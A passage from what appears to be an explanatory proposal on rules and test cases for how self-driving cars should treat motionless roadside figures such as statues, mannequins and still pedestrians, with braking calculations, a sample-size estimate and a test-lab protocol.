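3. The car may downgrade a figure beside the road from "may cross" to "staying put" on two kinds of evidence only. Either the car has observed the figure continuously for 20 seconds from less than 30 metres away without detecting movement, or a map entry confirmed within the past week shows a statue of the same height and shape within 30 centimetres of that spot. A low pedestrian score, missing leg motion, missing body heat or a nearby shop window is not enough.
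4. A downgrade shall change only the figure's predicted movement. The car shall continue to track the figure, leave at least 1 metre of space when passing, and cancel the downgrade as soon as the figure moves.
5. If the car has stopped for a figure that it then downgrades, it shall move off once its path is clear and pass at no more than 10 km/h. If it cannot leave enough space, it shall ask its driver or a remote operator for help. If nobody answers within 30 seconds, it shall take another route or park where it does not block traffic.
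6. The car shall downgrade fewer than one in 1,000 motionless people before the 20 seconds are over.

The inclusion rule in the first clause covers the people in Halloween costumes that Waymo wrote about, because they are alive. It also covers convincing mannequins, because reviewers can't rule out that they are alive. The rule doesn't require the car to determine whether a figure is alive. An obvious bronze statue may fall outside the rule in good light but would fall inside it in silhouette. The reviewers would cost money, but a maker needs them only for a sample of recordings.

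The third clause excludes cues such as walking legs and warm skin, which distinguish a person when present but don't identify a mannequin when absent. Its limits on map evidence also exclude figures that people move from place to place, such as Bengaluru's police mannequins.

The 20-second wait comes from the earlier example, in which only about 1% of the remaining figures were people who still wanted to cross. Passing slowly protects them, because at 10 km/h a car that takes half a second to react and then brakes at 8 metres per second squared stops in 1.9 metres. But 20 seconds may be too short for someone who steps off the kerb slowly, such as an older person with a walking frame. A maker should measure real waiting times, including those of people with disabilities, before setting the limit.

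The fifth clause covers a failed call for help because remote staff can't be the only solution. Axios' *Robotaxi operators learn from stumbles* (2026) explains that Waymo's cars call for remote guidance when a traffic light isn't working. When a power outage in San Francisco knocked out both traffic signals and mobile networks, many of the cars stopped and blocked traffic. The clause's time limit does not apply to people in the car's path, since the car must not drive at someone because it has waited too long. 404 Media's *Men Harassed A Woman In A Driverless Waymo, Trapping Her In Traffic* describes two men who stopped a robotaxi by standing in front of it. The car should stay where it is however long they stand there, and the passenger needs help from an operator or the police.

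A maker can check the last clause without endangering anyone. It would need recordings of 2,995 different motionless people, with none downgraded early, to show with 95% confidence that the rate of early downgrades is below one in 1,000. The sample should include people at bus stops, people looking at phones and people beside statues, because a sample of ordinary pedestrians would understate the rate.

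### Test cases

Each clause suggests situations in which a car that follows it would behave differently from one that doesn't.

| Situation | Correct response | Mistake that the test can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| A motionless person stands beside a mannequin in the same clothes at a crossing, then steps out | Stop, wait, and stop again when the person moves | Treating stillness as proof that both are lifeless |
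| An unmapped statue faces the road at a crossing | Stop gently, wait 20 seconds, then pass at up to 10 km/h | Waiting forever |
| A person stands where the map shows a statue that is no longer there | Treat the person as a pedestrian | Trusting an old map |
| A performer painted bronze stands still for a minute, then steps down | Cancel the downgrade and stop | Making the downgrade permanent |
| A mannequin stands in the lane | Stop or steer around it | Ignoring an obstacle because it is not a person |
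| Ten mannequins stand outside a shop, 2 metres from the lane | Pass without braking hard | Braking for human shapes that are out of the way |
| A parked bus carries a life-size picture of people | Pass the bus normally | Treating a picture as people in the road |
| A statue stands too close to a narrow lane, and the car has no phone connection | Take another route or park out of the way | Blocking the road while waiting for help |

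The laboratory can split the person-and-mannequin test into two parts so that nobody has to step in front of the car. In the perception part, a volunteer and a mannequin stand 1 metre apart behind a barrier while the car drives past and records both. The testers then swap the volunteer and the mannequin, so that a car can't pass the test by always picking the figure on the left.

In the braking part of the test, an articulated dummy replaces the volunteer. It stands still for 25 seconds, then steps out just as the car moves off. Under the first clause, the dummy still counts as a pedestrian if reviewers can't tell from the car's recordings that it isn't a person. A car that has merged the two figures into one object, or has stopped tracking them, is likely to react late.

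In the test with the statue at the crossing, the laboratory should place a second vehicle behind the car, or at least measure how hard the car brakes. A car travelling at 50 km/h that detects the statue 60 metres away can stop by braking steadily at 1.6 metres per second squared, which a driver behind could easily match. If it reacts only at 20 metres, it must brake at 4.8 metres per second squared. The car stops before the crossing in both cases, but reacting late is much more likely to cause a rear-end crash.

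For the mannequins outside the shop, the laboratory could use the limit from the US false-activation tests, in which the car may add no more than about 2.5 metres per second squared of deceleration. It should run the same test with living volunteers behind a barrier in the same places. A car that stays within the limit beside the mannequins but brakes hard for the volunteers is reacting too strongly to people who are not in its path.

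A car should have to pass every test in the set, because extreme strategies can pass some of them. A car that waits indefinitely for every human shape would pass the test with the person and the mannequin but fail the one with the statue. A car that ignores everything motionless would pass the shop test but fail when the performer steps down. A maker could still tune the software to a particular statue or dummy, so the laboratory should choose the figures, their clothes and their positions shortly before the test and keep them secret until it begins.
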